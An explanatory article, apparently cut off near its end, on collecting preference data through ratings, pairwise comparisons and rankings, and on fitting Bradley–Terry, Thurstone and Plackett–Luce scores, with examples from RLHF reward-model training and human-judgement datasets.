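# Pairwise comparison versus ranking for collecting and validating preference data

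## What preference data are and how they are collected

Preference data record which of several options a person or a language model favours. Psychologists have collected them since the 1920s, and health economists use them to find out, for example, how much risk of side effects patients will accept for a longer life. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now collect them on a large scale. The options, called items here, can be texts, policies, values or anything else that can be compared. The person or model that states the preference is called the judge.

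In AI, preference data have two main uses, the first of which is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people competing answers from a language model and record which one they choose. They then fit a reward model, a program that predicts such choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers rely on people's choices because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer. Because human judgements are costly to collect, many teams use judgements from another model instead.

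Preference data are also used to rank AI systems. Visitors to the website Arena type a question, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns these votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score based on its wins and losses. Votes cast after the names appear do not count.

### Five answers, five formats

Suppose a judge reads five answers, A to E, to the question of why the sky is blue. She likes B best, then A, C, D and E. A researcher could record this in any of the following ways.

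| Format | What the judge does | What goes into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Grades each answer from 1 to 5, one at a time | A 4, B 5, C 4, D 2, E 1 |
| Direct pairwise judgement | Sees two answers and picks one, for all ten pairs | B over A, A over C, A over D, A over E, B over C, B over D, B over E, C over D, C over E, D over E |
| Complete ranking | Sorts all five | B, A, C, D, E |
| Incomplete sorted list | Names the best two in order | B, A |
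| Best–worst scaling | Picks the best and the worst from each of five sets of four | ABCD: B, D; ABCE: B, E; ABDE: B, E; ACDE: A, E; BCDE: B, E |

Only the ratings contain information about how good the answers are in themselves. If the judge had thought all five were poor, her grades would have been lower, but the other four records would have looked the same. A well-known weakness of ratings is that they depend on people's "response styles", which Sung and Wu (2018) describe in *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)*. Some people stay near the middle of any scale and others go to the ends, whatever they are grading. Comparisons largely remove this problem, because nobody can favour every item at once. A coarse scale also hides small differences. The judge gave A and C the same grade, but picked A when she saw them side by side.

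*Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* (Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual summary of best–worst data, which subtracts the number of times a judge called an item worst from the number of times she called it best. Here B gets +4, A +1, C 0, D −1 and E −4. These scores reproduce the complete ranking from five questions instead of ten, but each question required reading four answers, so the saving in effort is smaller than the number of questions suggests.

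If a judge ranks five answers B, A, C, D, E, we can deduce that she prefers B to D, although nobody asked her to compare those two directly. This deduced preference is called an implied pair. The complete ranking yields ten implied pairs. If she lists only B and A, in that order, the list yields seven, provided that leaving an answer out means placing it below those two. It yields none among C, D and E. Ratings also imply pairs, and some training datasets consist entirely of such pairs. Lambert describes datasets whose makers had each answer graded separately, then paired the highest-graded answer with a randomly chosen lower-graded one.

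Researchers use implied pairs because asking about every pair directly takes many questions. With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five items need 10 questions and twenty need 190. Some of the answers will also be of little use. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) gives the example of comparing the two worst items when the goal is to find the best. Sung and Wu try to get several kinds of data from one task. Their judges drag all the items onto a single line, with no two at the same point, and the positions give a rating for each item, an order, and a set of implied pairs.

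Pairwise questions differ in the replies they allow. Lambert shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out ties. The developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced every reply to a win or loss before training. NVIDIA's tool for comparing models offers a five-point scale, along with buttons for "both bad" and for skipping the match. A forced-choice question allows no tie, abstention or "it depends". Its result is easy to overinterpret because, as Lambert points out, the winning answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

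### Indifference and transitivity

Every implied pair rests on the assumption that the judge's preferences are transitive. The notation X ≽ Y means that she considers X at least as good as Y. She is indifferent between X and Y if both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X hold, as she might be between two answers that differ only by a comma. Her preferences are transitive if X ≽ Z holds whenever X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z do. For example, if she likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, then she likes tea at least as much as cocoa.

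Real preferences can break this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who dislikes sugar is indifferent at every step, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Strict preferences can also break the rule. For example, three boxes of Christmas ornaments each contain a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a more attractive red ball than box 2, box 2 has a more attractive green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a more attractive blue ball than box 1. In each comparison, the other two colours are equally attractive. A person who decides each pair by the one colour that differs in attractiveness will prefer box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.

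Direct pairwise judgements can reveal circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A ranking cannot record such preferences because it puts the items in a single order. The absence of contradictions within ranked lists is therefore no evidence that the judges' preferences were consistent.

A person may also have no preference to record. The encyclopedia describes someone who must choose one of five objects. If she knows that she prefers A to the rest, she need not form preferences among B, C, D and E. Other preferences never form, as when someone cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A complete ranking or a forced choice produces an answer in all these cases, and that answer looks like any other in the data.

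### Reliability, validity and ground truth

Reliability is the extent to which a question gets the same answer when it is asked again or put to another judge. Validity is the extent to which an answer reflects the preference it is meant to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates problems with both. Its example of poor reliability comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot greets the user and offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. To illustrate poor validity, the paper describes a hypothetical annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the project's designers meant "emotionally supportive". Her answers may be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Asking her again will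 not uncover the mistake; someone has to find out how she understood the word.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 cases in PRISM in which one annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Among these conflicts were 44 in which the exchanges were exactly the same, and the researchers attributed 25 of those to "non-attitudes", answers from people who hold no view on the matter. Because the 44 cases were selected for their conflicting scores, that proportion does not apply to the whole dataset. A 15-point difference also need not change which of two replies an annotator would pick, so the figures are weaker evidence of unreliability in comparisons than in ratings.

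*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has language models compare populations and half-lives, as well as jokes and moral dilemmas. Factual answers can be checked against an outside source, such as an almanac for populations, but preferences among jokes cannot, because a preference is, in the encyclopedia's terms, a subjective comparative evaluation. "Ground truth" for a preference can therefore only mean judgements collected carefully enough that other judgements, predictions or implied pairs may be checked against them. To collect them carefully, the researcher must know who the judges were and exactly what they saw, and must have asked some questions twice.

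The correct description of a group's preference can be a split instead of a single label. If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A, the accurate record is the 60–40 split. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for treating such disagreement as information and keeping each annotator's label, instead of following the common practice of merging them into one.

### Revealed or constructed?

There are two views of what a careful judgement measures. On one view, people have stable preferences, and their answers reveal them with some error. Economists have often built on this idea. Some went further and, following Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal, defined preference by choice itself, which is the origin of the term "revealed preference". On the other view, people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient.

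The classic evidence that people construct preferences when asked for them comes from gambling. *The Construction of Preference*, by Slovic, reviews an experiment in which players at a Las Vegas casino chose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, and the second gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when the same players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. If people were reporting a stored preference, choosing and pricing should give the same order. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price in money draws attention to the amounts of money at stake.

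Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect and at first failed. Two later studies did eliminate it, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have uncovered the players' real preferences or taught them new ones. The findings of Simon et al. (2008) are also ambiguous. People's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to where they had been, after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The shift suggests that people constructed preferences as they decided, though they evidently had a baseline to return to.

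In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one, and participants did not report the switch in 91% of these trials. The page did not show the two answers side by side, so weak memory for unfamiliar text probably accounts for part of the result. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each label reflects a settled view.

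Ghafouri and colleagues take a middle position that seems right. They place judges' answers on a spectrum from no preference, through weak preferences that depend on context, to stable ones. A clear difference in quality between two responses tends to produce a stable preference. The distinction matters when a ranking and a pairwise comparison disagree. If preferences are stable, at least one of the two results is wrong. If judges construct their preferences when asked, both results may accurately record what each question produced, and the better benchmark is the one whose question more closely resembles the decision the data will inform.

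### Three roles for a language model

A researcher can show a language model two answers and ask "Which is better?", "Which would most nurses choose?" or "Which do you prefer?" These similar prompts put the model in different roles, so the researcher needs a different human benchmark for each role, meaning a different set of human judgements to check the model against.

A model used as a **judge of quality** replaces human judges. Its judgements should be compared with those of several people who judged the same items, because the people's agreement with one another limits how closely the model can be expected to match them. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared a model's judgements of arguments with those of 288 people and found that it matched the majority vote 72.0% of the time. Whether that is good depends on how often a single person matches the majority. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement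 recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measures this limit with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that reaches 1 when two judges always agree. The model's kappa with the human majority was 0.48, against 0.724 between human experts, which the paper reports as 67% of human agreement. This comparison slightly favours the model, since a majority vote is usually more consistent than one expert's judgement.

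As a **predictor**, the model forecasts what a group would say, regardless of its own view of quality. People can also separate these two tasks. *SP-Rank* (2026) asked 1,152 participants for both their own answer and a forecast of other people's. The benchmark must be a sample of the group and must preserve the spread of its answers, since *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated respondents matched human averages but varied too little. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited 37 models as substitutes for survey respondents. On its score for closeness to the human data, the best model reached 0.81, a statistical baseline fitted to other respondents reached 0.82, and the same people's real answers reached 0.89. When the target is one person, the benchmark is that person's own judgements. Some of these can serve as examples for the model, as in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026),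 while others test its predictions.

When the model is the **subject**, the researcher wants to learn about the model itself. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives models two observations about the world, asks which implied state they would prefer and accepts only "A" or "B". *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted scores to the pairwise choices of seven models. The scores predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, though the paper also reports a gap between the scores and the models' behaviour. Some philosophers would deny that a machine has preferences in the sense of states of mind, while granting that its choices can form a pattern worth describing. Either way, the ground truth about that pattern is the model's own answers to repeated and reworded questions. Human judgements are needed only when the aim is to learn whether the model's choices resemble people's,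 and the people then need to have answered the same questions in the same format.

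## How comparisons and rankings are turned into scores

Arena's leaderboard, reward models and the scores that researchers fit to a language model's own choices are all based on the same kind of calculation. It uses a record of which item won each comparison to give every item a number. The difference between two items' numbers determines how likely one is to beat the other. Researchers can then use the numbers to predict results for pairs that nobody compared, though the accuracy of those predictions depends on how well the calculation's assumptions hold.

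### Scores from pairs

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his model of comparison in 1927. He supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. The impressions of item A vary around a fixed value, *s*(A), following the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. Items with similar values therefore trade wins, while items far apart almost never do. In the general version, some items' impressions may vary more than others', and the impressions of two items may rise and fall together. The simplest version, Case V, assumes that all impressions vary equally and independently. The chance that A beats B is then

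P(A over B) = Φ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The unit of the scale is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions.

The Bradley–Terry model takes its name from two statisticians who set it out in 1952, although Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with introducing it in 1929. It replaces the normal curve with the logistic one:

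P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))).

It is often easier to work with an item's strength, *w*(A) = exp(*s*(A)), because the formula then becomes a simple share:

P(A over B) = *w*(A) / (*w*(A) + *w*(B)).

An item of strength 4 beats an item of strength 1 four times out of five. Both models assume that one number is enough to describe each item, that this number is the same for every opponent and judge, and that one comparison does not influence the next. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score does not change any prediction.

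Suppose that A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B beats C in 7 of 10, and that nobody has compared A with C. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds. A's odds of beating B are 8 to 2 and B's odds of beating C are 7 to 3, so A's odds of beating C are 4 × 7/3, or 28 to 3, which is a predicted win rate of 90.3%. Strengths of 28 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C reproduce all three figures. Thurstone's Case V instead adds the distances between scores. A win rate of 80% corresponds to a distance of 0.842 and one of 70% to a distance of 0.524, and their sum, 1.366, corresponds to a win rate of 91.4%. Telling the two predictions apart would take thousands of comparisons between A and C, so the choice between the models is mostly a matter of convenience.

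Researchers usually fit either model by maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed results most probable. The example has two pairs and two free differences between scores, so the fit is exact. With more pairs, an exact fit is rarely possible. The best Bradley–Terry scores are then those that make each item's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and a computer finds them by adjusting the scores repeatedly. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats the two models as members of one family and shows that finding the scores is a convex problem, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall.

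Gaps in the data can make the method fail in two ways. If no chain of comparisons links some items to the others, the method can't determine their relative position. And if an item wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite. This happens easily with few comparisons. An item with a true win rate of 80% has about an 11% chance of winning ten out of ten. A common remedy is to add imaginary results. By default, the software presented in *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) gives each item half a win and half a loss against an invented opponent. This keeps every score finite and pulls the scores slightly closer together.

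A reward model also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but a neural network computes the score from the text of the prompt and the answer, so it can score answers that no judge has seen. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across the recorded pairs.

### Ties

Neither formula has room for a judge who answers "about the same". *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering system that searches the web, counted a tie as half a win for each answer when training its reward model. That draws the two scores together, but it gives no estimate of how often ties should occur. In 1970 Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model by making the tie a third outcome, with a strength of its own:

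P(tie) = δ√(*w*(A)*w*(B)) / (*w*(A) + *w*(B) + δ√(*w*(A)*w*(B))).

The probability that A wins has the same denominator, with *w*(A) as the numerator. The number δ measures how readily judges declare a tie. Two equally strong items tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), and ties become rarer as the difference in strength grows. Among comparisons that produce a winner, the odds are the same as before.

Davidson illustrated the model with data from people who each tasted two of six brands of chocolate pudding. Tasters compared the first two brands 57 times, preferring one 19 times, preferring the other 22 times and declaring a tie 16 times. Turner and colleagues refitted the model to the data for all six brands and estimated δ at about 0.75, so equally good puddings would tie 27% of the time. With the same δ, items as far apart as A and C would tie 18% of the time.

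Some ranking software instead treats a tie as a failure to measure a real difference between the items, and adds up the probabilities of every order that could underlie the tie. This is appropriate when the judge could not detect the difference, but not when she was indifferent. It is seldom possible to tell from the data which was the case.

### Scores from rankings

The Plackett–Luce model, which builds on work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975, extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge first picks the best item of all, then the best of those left, and so on until one remains. At each step an item's chance of selection is its share of the total strength still available. With the strengths from the example,

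P(A, B, C) = 28/(28 + 7 + 3) × 7/(7 + 3) ≈ 0.52.

When there are only two items, the Plackett–Luce formula is the same as Bradley–Terry's. The models also agree on pairs inside longer rankings. The three orders that place A above C are ABC, ACB and BAC, with probabilities of 0.516, 0.221 and 0.166. These add up to 0.903, which is also the Bradley–Terry probability for a direct comparison. Under Plackett–Luce, a ranking and a set of pairwise questions therefore measure the same scores, but people may not behave as the model assumes.

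The main assumption is Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on the other options. Fang and colleagues mention the best-known objection, the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the axiom requires all three options to be equally likely, so the chance of driving falls from a half to a third. In reality, the two buses would split the existing bus passengers, and the chance of driving would stay at a half. Language models often produce several nearly identical answers to a prompt, so the objection also applies to rankings of their answers.

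Plackett–Luce can also be described much like Thurstone's model. The judge forms one impression of each item and sorts the items by those impressions. If the impressions follow the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, instead of the normal distribution, the rankings follow Plackett–Luce exactly.

Maximum likelihood also works here, since the probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices. Turner and colleagues fitted 5,000 rankings of ten items in 1.4 seconds. Calculating how uncertain the scores are can be harder. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, give a formula that requires more computation as the number of possible orders grows, so they did not use the full-ranking method on races with 14 horses.

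### Why 36 implied pairs are not 36 observations

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes–no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. One comparison without ties therefore carries at most 1 bit. Nine items can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 18.5, so a strict ranking of nine items carries up to 18.5 bits. Predictable results carry less. If Bradley–Terry predicts the result of comparing A with C with 90% confidence, that comparison would carry only about 0.47 bits on average. Bits measure how much an answer narrows down the possible records, whether or not it reflects a preference, so a ranking made at random can still carry 18.5 bits.

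A ranking of nine items implies 36 pairwise comparisons. Thirty-six separate yes–no answers could form about 69 billion different patterns, so they could carry up to 36 bits, almost twice as much as the ranking. Only 362,880 of those patterns fit a single order. If a ranking places A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so comparing A with C adds no information.

If three separate questions were answered independently with the example's win rates of 80%, 70% and 90.3%, about 11% of the sets of three answers would form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, whereas rankings never do.

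Errors spread in the same way. If the judge misreads one answer and places it last instead of first, she reverses eight implied pairs. If each impression of an answer is a random draw, nine draws determine all 36 pairs in the ranking, whereas 36 separate questions would involve 72 draws. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that under Plackett–Luce only pairs with no item in common have independent results. Nine items contain at most four such pairs. The paper suggests that even this number probably depends partly on the model's assumptions, because a real judge who ranked several copies of the same two items together would be unlikely to judge each copy afresh.

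Han and Xu proved that if judges' complete rankings follow Plackett–Luce, a researcher can split them into pairs, fit Bradley–Terry as if the pairs were independent, and get scores that approach the true ones as the data grow, provided the comparisons connect the items well enough. With a large dataset, this method is somewhat less precise than fitting whole rankings, according to *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) explains that when rankings are incomplete, using every implied pair can bias the scores no matter how much data there is.

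The margins of error are a bigger problem. If the rankings from 100 judges are each split into 36 pairs, a program will treat the pairs as 3,600 independent observations and calculate margins that are too narrow. A researcher can avoid this by resampling whole rankings, so that all the pairs from one judge are included or left out together.

### How InstructGPT used rankings

OpenAI encountered this dependence when it built InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It hired about 40 contractors to judge answers from its language models. To speed up the work, it asked them to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking implied 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The dataset for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts.

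At first the developers shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them as separate examples. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Each of nine answers appears in eight pairs, so a single pass could train the model on the same text eight times. The developers then kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged over them:

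loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)) over the *N* pairs from the prompt.

Here *r* is the reward model's score, σ is the logistic function and *N* is between 6 and 36. The overfitting stopped and accuracy on new data improved. Training also took less computation, because the model processed each of nine answers once instead of reprocessing them for each of 36 pairs. Lambert adds that without the division by *N*, prompts with more answers would dominate the training. A prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

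The change affected how the developers grouped and weighted the pairs, but they still used the Bradley–Terry formula. A Plackett–Luce loss, which uses each ranking as a whole, is also practical. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning how strong preferences are, uses one. It has to keep the members of a ranking in the same training batch, which had little effect on performance.

### What recent datasets contain

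Pairs remain the usual format for training reward models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to their being simple and fitting directly into models of choice such as Bradley–Terry. But "pair" means several different things in the datasets of 2026.

In some datasets, a person compared the two answers directly. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two answers side by side and gave their preference on a five-point scale. The researchers kept 821 judgements from 87 people. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of cases. Because "slightly better" judgements proved unreliable, the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". This makes the test cleaner but excludes close calls.

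*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) converts scientists' ratings of hypotheses into pairs and leaves out some of the possible pairs to prevent overfitting, which is another way to address the problem that OpenAI met. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) used automatic scoring and human verification to produce 1,331 pairs of legal answers. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with one another, and with the automatic labels, about 80% of the time. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an algorithm selects two answers and a large language model compares them.

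The dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 5,386 pairs for 2,243 prompts. An expert wrote the winning answer in 91% of the pairs. Most prompts have one winner, which is paired separately with two or three rejected answers from models, so the pairs don't record which rejected answer was better. A dataset like this resembles a set of rankings that record only the top answer, even though every row looks like a direct pairwise judgement.

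### What Bradley–Terry recovers when its assumptions fail

Suppose the researcher then asks about A and C directly, and A wins only 6 times out of 10. If the true rate were exactly 90.3%, a result this low would occur about 1% of the time. But that prediction is uncertain because it rests on just 20 comparisons. A standard likelihood-ratio test accounts for this and gives a *p*-value of about 0.13, so the result is only a warning. With 100 comparisons of each pair and the same percentages, the *p*-value would be below one in 500,000.

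If 80%, 70% and 60% were the true rates, there would be no circle, since A beats both of the others and B beats C. (Circles require separate tests.) But the rates would break a stricter rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates, here 80%. Fang and colleagues explain that every model in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone family satisfies this rule, so switching from one to the other would not help.

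Such rates can arise when judges use different criteria for different pairs, as with the Christmas ornaments, but they can also arise when every judge is consistent. For example, if five of ten judges rank the items ABC, three rank them CAB, one BAC and one BCA, then eight prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C and six prefer A to C. If a different group of people had answered each question, a researcher could not tell from the totals whether individual judges were inconsistent or disagreed with one another.

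Rankings have an advantage in identifying hidden types of judge, although pairwise choices sometimes suffice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify these types and that rankings of at least three items are necessary, but this is too strong as a general claim. Fang and colleagues report a 2022 result for populations made up of two groups that each follow Bradley–Terry. With at least five items and data on every pair, the pairwise win rates almost always suffice to separate the groups. Neither result helps with three items and one answer per judge.

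Researchers can fit Bradley–Terry scores even to data that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, averaged over pairs with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons. The scores therefore depend on which pairs the researcher asked about most often as well as on the judges' preferences.

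The table shows how Bradley–Terry's win rates for the same observed percentages change with the number of comparisons.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted to A–B and B–C only | Fitted to all pairs, 10 comparisons each | Fitted to all pairs, with 100 comparisons of A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 80.0% | 67.0% | 61.0% |
| B over C | 70% | 70.0% | 57.0% | 51.0% |
| A over C | 60% | 90.3% | 73.0% | 61.9% |

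The preferences are the same in both columns, but the fitted scores depend on how often each pair was compared. With equal numbers of comparisons, the model's predictions differ from all three observed rates by 13 percentage points. When A–C comparisons dominate, the model fits that pair well but gives B and C nearly equal scores, although B won 7 of their 10 comparisons.

Bradley–Terry has too few free parameters to fit the results better. With nine items, it has to produce 36 win rates from eight differences between scores. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) extends the model by splitting the results into a consistent hierarchy and a cyclic remainder, and estimates both. In the example, the log odds for A–B and B–C add up to 2.23, while the observed value for A–C is 0.41. The gap of 1.83 is the remainder, which ordinary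 Bradley–Terry has to spread over the three pairs as error. The extension needs direct comparisons of every pair, since rankings contain no cycles.

A reward model can fit its comparisons well and still predict other preferences poorly. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the winners' source would produce it and the probability that the losers' source would. Pairs that set an expert's answer against a language model's nearly meet this condition. A reward model could fit them almost perfectly by learning to recognise expert writing, but its scores would then be of little use for predicting which of two model answers, or two experts' answers, a judge would prefer.

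## What an incomplete sorted list leaves out

When a sorted list is incomplete, the researcher has to fill in part of the record of wins and losses used to calculate the scores. The list "B, A" out of five answers implies seven pairwise preferences if the judge liked the three missing answers less, but only one if she never saw them. The list looks the same either way, so the researcher has to know how the judge produced it.

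### Kinds of incomplete list

A top-*k* list contains a judge's *k* favourites, in order, from a larger set that she could see. In a subset ranking, the researcher picks some of the items and the judge ranks all of those. *Bayesian Aggregation of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers* (Yi, Li and Liu, 2016) describes a study in which Peking University's School of Stomatology asked 69 orthodontists to assess 108 treated cases. To make the task easier, the school divided the cases into nine groups of twelve, and each expert ranked the cases within each group. Because no ranking compares cases from different groups, the rankings cover only 594 of the 5,778 possible pairs.

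Other lists are incomplete because the judge doesn't know every item. *Learning partially ranked data based on graph regularization* (Nakamura, Yano and Komaki, 2019) points out that people who rate films usually know only a few of the titles. Some lists are incomplete only by accident, as when a language model drops items while sorting a long list.

A list may also contain tied groups, as when a judge sorts films by star rating without ordering those with the same rating. *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings* (Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz, 2016) treats top-*k* lists as rankings with ties, since "B, then A, then the rest" has one large tie at the bottom. This is mathematically convenient, but it hides a difference between the two kinds of tie. A judge who gives C and D the same number of stars has assessed both and found them about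 equal, while one who leaves both out of her top two may strongly prefer one to the other.

Real lists can be hard to classify. Yi and colleagues also use 13 experts' rankings of 24 American football quarterbacks. One expert left out three of them, including Brian Hoyer and Eli Manning. Ten experts ranked Hoyer, seven of them last, so this expert probably thought little of him too. But eleven of the other twelve experts placed Manning between 11th and 19th, so this expert may have left him out for another reason.

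### Worse, unseen or unconsidered

If items are left off a list because they are worse than the listed ones, every listed item beats every absent one, but the absent items remain unordered among themselves. If the judge never saw an item, its absence implies no pairwise preferences. According to *Angle-Based Models for Ranking Data* (2017), an item missing from a top-*k* list must rank below *k*, whereas an item missing from a subset ranking could have any rank. The list "B, A" therefore fits 6 complete rankings of five items if it is a top-2 list and 60 if it is a subset ranking.

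An unconsidered item is one the judge could have listed but did not think of, as can happen when people name their favourite films from memory. Its absence is at best weak evidence that she likes it less. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) infer preferences from an online wine shop's sales data. They assume that a customer who bought one category of wine and not another prefers the first, but she may never have seen the second. Unless the analysis corrects for this, the wines that customers see most often will look better liked than they are.

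Researchers often assume what a missing item means without evidence. With ranked ballots, they commonly treat unranked candidates as tied for last. Zhang (2026), in *Ranking with Confidence*, objects that this treats neutrality or ignorance as disapproval, and proposes comparing two candidates using only the ballots that rank both. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) describes a compromise in which each unranked item gets the average of the remaining ranks. If someone ranked only their top two of five answers, the other three would each get rank 4, the average of 3, 4 and 5.

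Averaging the recorded positions can also give a wrong ranking. *Stochastic Rank Aggregation* (2013) gives an example with four items whose correct order is A, B, C, D. Three judges supply the lists "A, B", "B, C" and "C, D". The average positions are 1 for A, 1.5 for B, 1.5 for C and 2 for D, so B and C tie even though the only judge who ranked both preferred B.

### How correct pairs can produce the wrong winner

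Suppose 100 judges each see five policies and list their top two. Forty list policy P second and privately rank policy Q third. The other 60 list neither, and privately rank Q third and P last. The table shows the results for P and Q under different ways of treating unlisted policies.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Absent means worse; ignore judges who list neither | P wins 40–0 |
| Absent means worse; count half a win each if a judge lists neither | P wins 70–30 |
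| Absent items get the average remaining rank | P averages 3.2 and Q 4.0, so P is ahead |
| Absent means unknown; use only lists that contain both | No data |
| Ask every judge to choose between P and Q | Q wins 60–40 |

All 40 implied pairs are correct, since those judges do prefer P, but it is a mistake to treat them as representative of all 100 judges. We can tell from a judge's list which of the two she prefers only if she likes at least one of them enough to include it, and only P's supporters do. Without further assumptions, the lists show only that between 40 and 100 judges prefer P. Treating an unlisted item as "unknown" avoids the wrong answer but discards 40 correct pairs.

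Q is a compromise that no judge loves or hates, while P divides the judges. Short lists favour divisive items like P because they record enthusiasm but not strong dislike.

Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, use the rule in the table's first row when voters name only the top item out of four. They count a vote towards a pair if it names one of the two items and discard it for that pair otherwise. The rule is easier to defend in their study because the questions, some of them about geography, have a correct ranking that every voter is trying to report. It is riskier when groups of judges have different preferences.

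In the worst case, an item that every judge sees and most prefer can lose every recorded comparison. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) gives a hypothetical example in which 80% of judges rank A first out of three items and the rest rank it last, but the data include only each judge's second and third choices. A then appears only in the lists of judges who ranked it last.

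### The case for asking directly

The example supports a wider argument that direct pairwise judgements make better ground truth than incomplete lists. The argument depends on four premises, each open to challenge.

One premise is that the judge considered both items in the pair. A direct question shows her both, so neither can be missing because she forgot it. But she may not know enough to compare them, and if the choice is forced she has to answer anyway. *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) discusses the website All Our Ideas, where people can click "I can't decide" and say why, for example because the two ideas seem the same or because they don't know enough about them. A list can offer similar protection if the researcher displays every item and lets judges mark the ones they do not recognise. An item's absence from the list is then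 informative, which matters because six of the seven pairs implied by the list "B, A" depend on an item being absent. If the aim is to predict what customers will buy, the researcher also needs to predict which wines they will fail to think of.

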